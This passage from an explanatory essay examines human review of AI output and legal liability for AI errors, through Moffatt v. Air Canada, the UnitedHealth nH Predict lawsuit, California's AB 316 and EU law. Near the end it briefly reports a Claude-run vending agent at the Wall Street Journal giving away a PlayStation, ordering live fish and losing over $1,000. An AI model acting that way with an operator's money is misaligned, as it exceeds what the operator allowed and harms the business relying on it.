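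Such records can do damage if managers turn them into targets. During Penda's rollout, the officers best at clearing red alerts eventually left none unresolved. In the later trial, experts judged about 4% of red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so an officer who changes a decision to clear every alert will sometimes make a good decision worse. Scoring whether a change was right would be safer than scoring whether the reviewer made one. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

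Reviewers could also record their own decision before they see the AI's. This should reduce anchoring, but it won't eliminate it. In the study of citations, physicians who had reached the right answer unaided still abandoned it about two-thirds of the time when wrong advice came with a source that seemed to support it. Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers to do the underlying task regularly without AI, and a hospital could use those sessions to check whether reviewers' skills are declining.

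To set a limit on caseload, a deployer could randomly vary how many cases reviewers get and compare the share of planted errors they catch. Suppose a bank's reviewer catches 80% of errors at 20 cases an hour and 50% at 40. If the agent gets 5% of cases wrong, errors remain in 1% of reviewed cases at 20 an hour and 2.5% at 40. But she catches an average of 0.8 errors an hour at the slower pace and one at the faster. If 40 cases arrive every hour and the bank has only one reviewer, limiting her to a random 20 would let more errors through than having her review all 40. In this example, a caseload limit improves safety only if the bank also hires a second reviewer, holds back the unreviewed cases or gives the agent less work.

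## Who is legally responsible when an AI worker errs

When a reviewer misses an AI system's error and somebody is hurt, a court may have to decide who pays. Take the patient whose amoxicillin allergy was left out of a note by an AI scribe. Her family doctor signed the note, and six months later an urgent-care doctor prescribed the drug. Suppose she had a severe reaction that cost her $50,000. She could sue either doctor, the practice that employs her family doctor, or the scribe's vendor, but not the scribe itself, because software isn't a legal person and owns nothing. The details vary by country, but each claim has a weak point when an AI system did the work.

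### Negligence and the doctor who signed

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that her doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, and thereby caused her injury. The doctor clearly owes her a duty of care, so the dispute would be about whether the doctor met that standard and whether any failure caused the injury.

One test of carelessness comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that it is negligent to skip a precaution if:

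B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the amount by which it reduces the chance of harm, and L the size of the harm. Suppose 2 in 10,000 patients who mention a drug allergy later receive the drug because of the scribe, and a second look at the allergy line would halve that risk. If L is $50,000, the second look is worth $5 per patient. It takes 30 seconds, or about $1.50 of a doctor's time, so skipping it looks negligent. But the doctor can't tell which notes are missing an allergy and has to check them all. If only one patient in ten mentions an allergy, the check is worth 50 cents a note, which is less than it costs, unless it also catches other errors.

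In malpractice cases, courts mostly ask expert witnesses what competent doctors do. Doctors have little settled practice for checking AI drafts, and if most of them skim, skimming could become the legal standard. A doctor sued over an error in an AI-drafted note could also cite experiments in which trained physicians missed many AI errors, and argue that a competent colleague would have missed this one too. If the court agrees, the patient's claim against the doctor fails even though the note was wrong.

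The family doctor might add that the urgent-care doctor should have asked about allergies before prescribing. A court can divide responsibility between them, and in some places the patient can collect full damages from either doctor.

### The employer, the vendor and the contract

An employer is normally liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. This rule, called vicarious liability, lets a patient claim against a medical practice, but only if an employee was at fault. When an AI agent sends a refund or renews a prescription without anyone's involvement, there may be no employee at fault. The practice could still be negligent itself, for example if it bought an AI scribe without testing it.

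*Employed Algorithms* (2023), by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, proposes a labour model of corporate liability for AI. A court that treated an agent as an employee could ask whether a competent clerk would have made the same mistake. That seems a fair test when an agent issues a wrong refund, but it works less well for errors no clerk would make, or for work no clerk could do at the agent's speed.

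Product liability law applies to the vendor. In many legal systems, a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took care. But American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and "defective" is hard to define for a system known to make mistakes. An AI scribe that leaves out one allergy in 100 may be working exactly as its designers expected. An injured patient would probably have to show that a safer design was feasible, and the vendor would reply that it told doctors to check every draft.

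The contract between the vendor and the practice determines how they split the cost. Vendors often cap their liability at a year's fees. If the practice pays $3,000 a year for the scribe and has to compensate the patient in full, it can recover at most $3,000 of the $50,000 from the vendor. The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract. Companies that deal with patients directly can try to limit patients' claims, however, as Doctronic's terms did before Utah objected.

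### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on an AI system's bad advice concerns an airline and a claim for a few hundred dollars. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week, and spent months asking for a partial refund. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay.

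*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated an error by the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also held that customers didn't have to check one page against another.

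Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal made two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour, so by its own figures the damages should have been $670.88.

The principle is sound and would apply just as well to a bank whose voice bot misstates a fee, but the tribunal's reasoning is weaker. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care, but it didn't discuss how the airline had tested the chatbot or how much testing would have been enough. In effect, it came close to holding the airline liable for any false statement by the chatbot. In a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases.

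In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal didn't decide whether contract terms could protect a company from liability for its chatbot's errors, because Air Canada said its terms protected it but never produced them. The case also didn't test when relying on a chatbot is unreasonable, since Moffatt's reliance was plainly reasonable. A customer who persuaded a bank's chatbot to promise a free mortgage would have much more trouble showing reasonable reliance.

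### The UnitedHealth case

A much larger dispute concerns whether an AI tool made decisions that an insurer had promised to leave to people. The plaintiffs are patients, or the estates of patients, who had Medicare Advantage plans from UnitedHealth, which are private plans that replace the US government's own Medicare insurance. The patients needed further care after a serious illness or injury, for instance in a nursing facility, and UnitedHealth refused to pay for some or all of it. Some patients paid for the care themselves and others went without.

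The plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out their allegations, which the court had to assume were true at that stage. A program called nH Predict compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much care the patient will need. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment and threatened to fire staff who deviated from them. They also say the company must have known that the tool was inaccurate, because more than 90% of denials were reversed on appeal.

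That last figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, so, like the re-marking results in Texas, it isn't an error rate. If 20 of 1,000 refused patients appeal and 18 win, the reversal rate is 90%, but the share of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 1.8% to 99.8%. A reversal rate that high should still have prompted the insurer to look into the refusals nobody appealed.

UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. In 2023 a spokesman said the nH Predict tool was a guide to the help a patient might need and didn't make coverage decisions, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who may approve care but not refuse it. The company says they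 send each case they can't approve to one of about 122 doctors, who decides under Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

According to the same filing, coordinators use nH Predict to help set when they review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. So even on the company's account, the tool can have some influence on coverage. If it predicts a 14-day stay, a coordinator may review the patient on day 14 instead of day 20, and a doctor may then end her cover earlier than anyone would otherwise have considered. The court will have to decide roughly whether that counts as the tool making the decision.

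### What survived, and why

In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims, including unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and breaches of state insurance law. He dismissed them because federal Medicare law already regulates how these insurers make coverage decisions and overrides state law on the same subject. The dismissal was not a finding that UnitedHealth had behaved well.

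The two surviving claims are breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. They survived because UnitedHealth stated in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made the decisions. The court can check whether the company kept that promise without ruling on whether any refusal was medically reasonable.

This makes the case narrower than most headlines suggest. It depends on whether doctors really made the decisions, not on how accurate nH Predict was. An insurer whose documents said that software might decide claims would have avoided this argument, though it would still have to obey Medicare's rules.

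The judge also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four levels of appeal, which patients must normally complete before they sue. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won, and paid the few who got near the end so that no case reached a court. If that is true, the appeals couldn't catch wrong decisions as they are supposed to.

In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) decided what UnitedHealth must hand over:

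| UnitedHealth must disclose | It need not disclose |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | Its source code, data, rules and medical guidelines |
| Records of the company's AI Review Board on the tool, and the members' names | Internal investigations of its other AI tools |
| Savings it expected on this kind of care when it bought naviHealth | Its general revenue and profits |
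| Evaluation, pay and discipline records for care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth staff |

These documents may well show what the tool was for, but probably not how often it was wrong. The order also cites a Senate report that found UnitedHealth's refusals of post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This suggests that the software increased refusals, but the company brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time, which could also explain the rise.

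No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In August, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) noted that lawyers hadn't questioned any factual witnesses under oath and that nobody had yet argued whether the case could proceed as a class action. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to request class-action status and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began. Those dates may have slipped, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September asked both sides to propose new ones, and Georgetown Law's case tracker lists a further scheduling order on 18 September.

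The two sides also disagree about how much a broken promise of this kind is worth. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members paid for claims review that they didn't get. UnitedHealth replies that many members pay no premium, and that courts can't second-guess rates a regulator has approved. The September order lets UnitedHealth raise the defence about approved rates but doesn't rule on whether that defence is right.

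### California's ban on blaming the AI

California now bars the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. Assembly Bill 316 became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule therefore covers both vendors and deployers.

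The prohibition is narrow, as Baker Botts says. The patient with the allergy would still have to prove negligence or a defect. Defendants can dispute causation and foreseeability, and according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they may also present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The doctor could blame the vendor for the draft, and the vendor could respond that the doctor should have checked it.

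Foreseeability may be the larger gap. A bank whose agent sent money to a stranger could no longer argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Courts will have to decide how much of that argument to accept, and a deployer that never tested its agent shouldn't benefit from not knowing what it might do. The law still has some value because it forces defendants to talk about what people did.

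### The European Union's two laws

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) removes several of the patient's difficulties. It explicitly treats software, including cloud software, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial update may bring them under the new one.

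The patient would need to prove that the scribe was defective and caused her injury, but not that the vendor was careless. A court could order the vendor to disclose evidence. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, and she could show that a defect was likely, the court could presume one. The vendor would remain liable for faulty updates under its control, and couldn't exclude any of this liability by contract. But the patient would have to persuade a court that a scribe sold with instructions to check every draft was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

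The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it helps patients much more than pupils or bank customers.

The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties in advance on the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, including those that assess pupils' learning or people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a school could appoint a well-trained teacher to supervise its marking software and never find out whether she notices wrong marks.

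These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as marking and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

| Error | Could the Product Liability Directive apply? | Do the AI Act's high-risk duties apply? |
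|---|---|---|
| A scribe omits an allergy and the patient is injured | Yes, if the scribe was defective | Probably only if it is a medical device that needs outside certification |
| An engine marks a pupil's essay too low | No | Yes |
| An agent refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it | No | Yes |
| A chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about a refund | No | Probably not |

Regulators can fine companies that breach the AI Act, but the Act doesn't give wronged pupils or borrowers a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make compensation claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Pupils and borrowers therefore depend on national law, which may still require them to prove that somebody was careless.

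### Many hands

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act suits agents badly because it was designed for systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and for companies with distinct roles. They illustrate the problem with an office vending machine run by Anthropic's Claude. After improvements, the agent did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Someone who inspected it at Anthropic wouldn't have predicted what happened at the Journal.

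They also argue that nobody sees the whole system. In the earlier example of a lending agent that misreads self-employed income, suppose one company updated the underlying model, a second built the agent and tested it only on salaried applicants, and the bank gave its loan officers summaries that left out the income calculation. Each may have met its own obligations. The Act relies on providers to tell companies further down the chain what they need to know, and Gardhouse and colleagues think this can't make up for the fragmented responsibility.

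One can reply that the law already deals with products made by many companies. A car contains parts from hundreds of suppliers, but a driver injured by a faulty brake can claim from the carmaker, which can then try to recover the money from the brake's maker. The new directive extends this approach to software. It can make the makers of a product and of its components liable together, and it treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. The AI Act also puts duties on deployers as well as providers. On this view, the victim needs one defendant that can pay, and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves.

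This reply is strong for the patient with the allergy but much weaker for the self-employed borrower, because the directive doesn't cover her loss and she may never learn that an error occurred. Compensation also comes too late to stop the agent from refusing the next thousand applicants. Preventing those refusals requires someone to monitor the whole system while it runs, and the bank is the obvious candidate because it can see the results. Making the bank answer to the customer, whichever supplier was at fault, would give it a reason to demand the information it needs.

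### Insurance

In practice an insurer often pays. A doctor's malpractice policy normally covers claims of professional negligence. If the court decides that any competent doctor would have missed the omission, the insurer may pay her legal costs but owes the patient nothing. Coverage is even less certain for a decision that no professional made, because many policies predate AI agents and neither include nor exclude them. Utah's insurance rule for companies in its sandbox is a sensible way to remove this doubt.

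Little public evidence exists on what such cover costs or how often it has paid out. Insurers have reason to be cautious, because short pilots don't give them enough data to set a price. For an AI prescriber, even 1,250 patients without harm would be compatible with a harm rate of 0.24%. If the average claim were $250,000, the expected cost could be up to $600 per patient, for a service that charged $4 per renewal. An insurer would presumably start from the claims record of human prescribers and guess how the AI differs.

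Insurers rely on their customers making different mistakes at different times. If each of 1,000 clinics has an independent 1% chance of a claim in a year, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. If all the clinics use the same AI scribe, and there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update harms a patient at all of them, the average is still ten claims a year. But the insurer would get no claims in most years and 1,000 in a bad one, which could bankrupt it.

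Some insurers may choose not to cover this risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies are separate from malpractice cover, but a hospital or bank that deploys an agent could find that it has accepted liability for errors its insurer won't cover.
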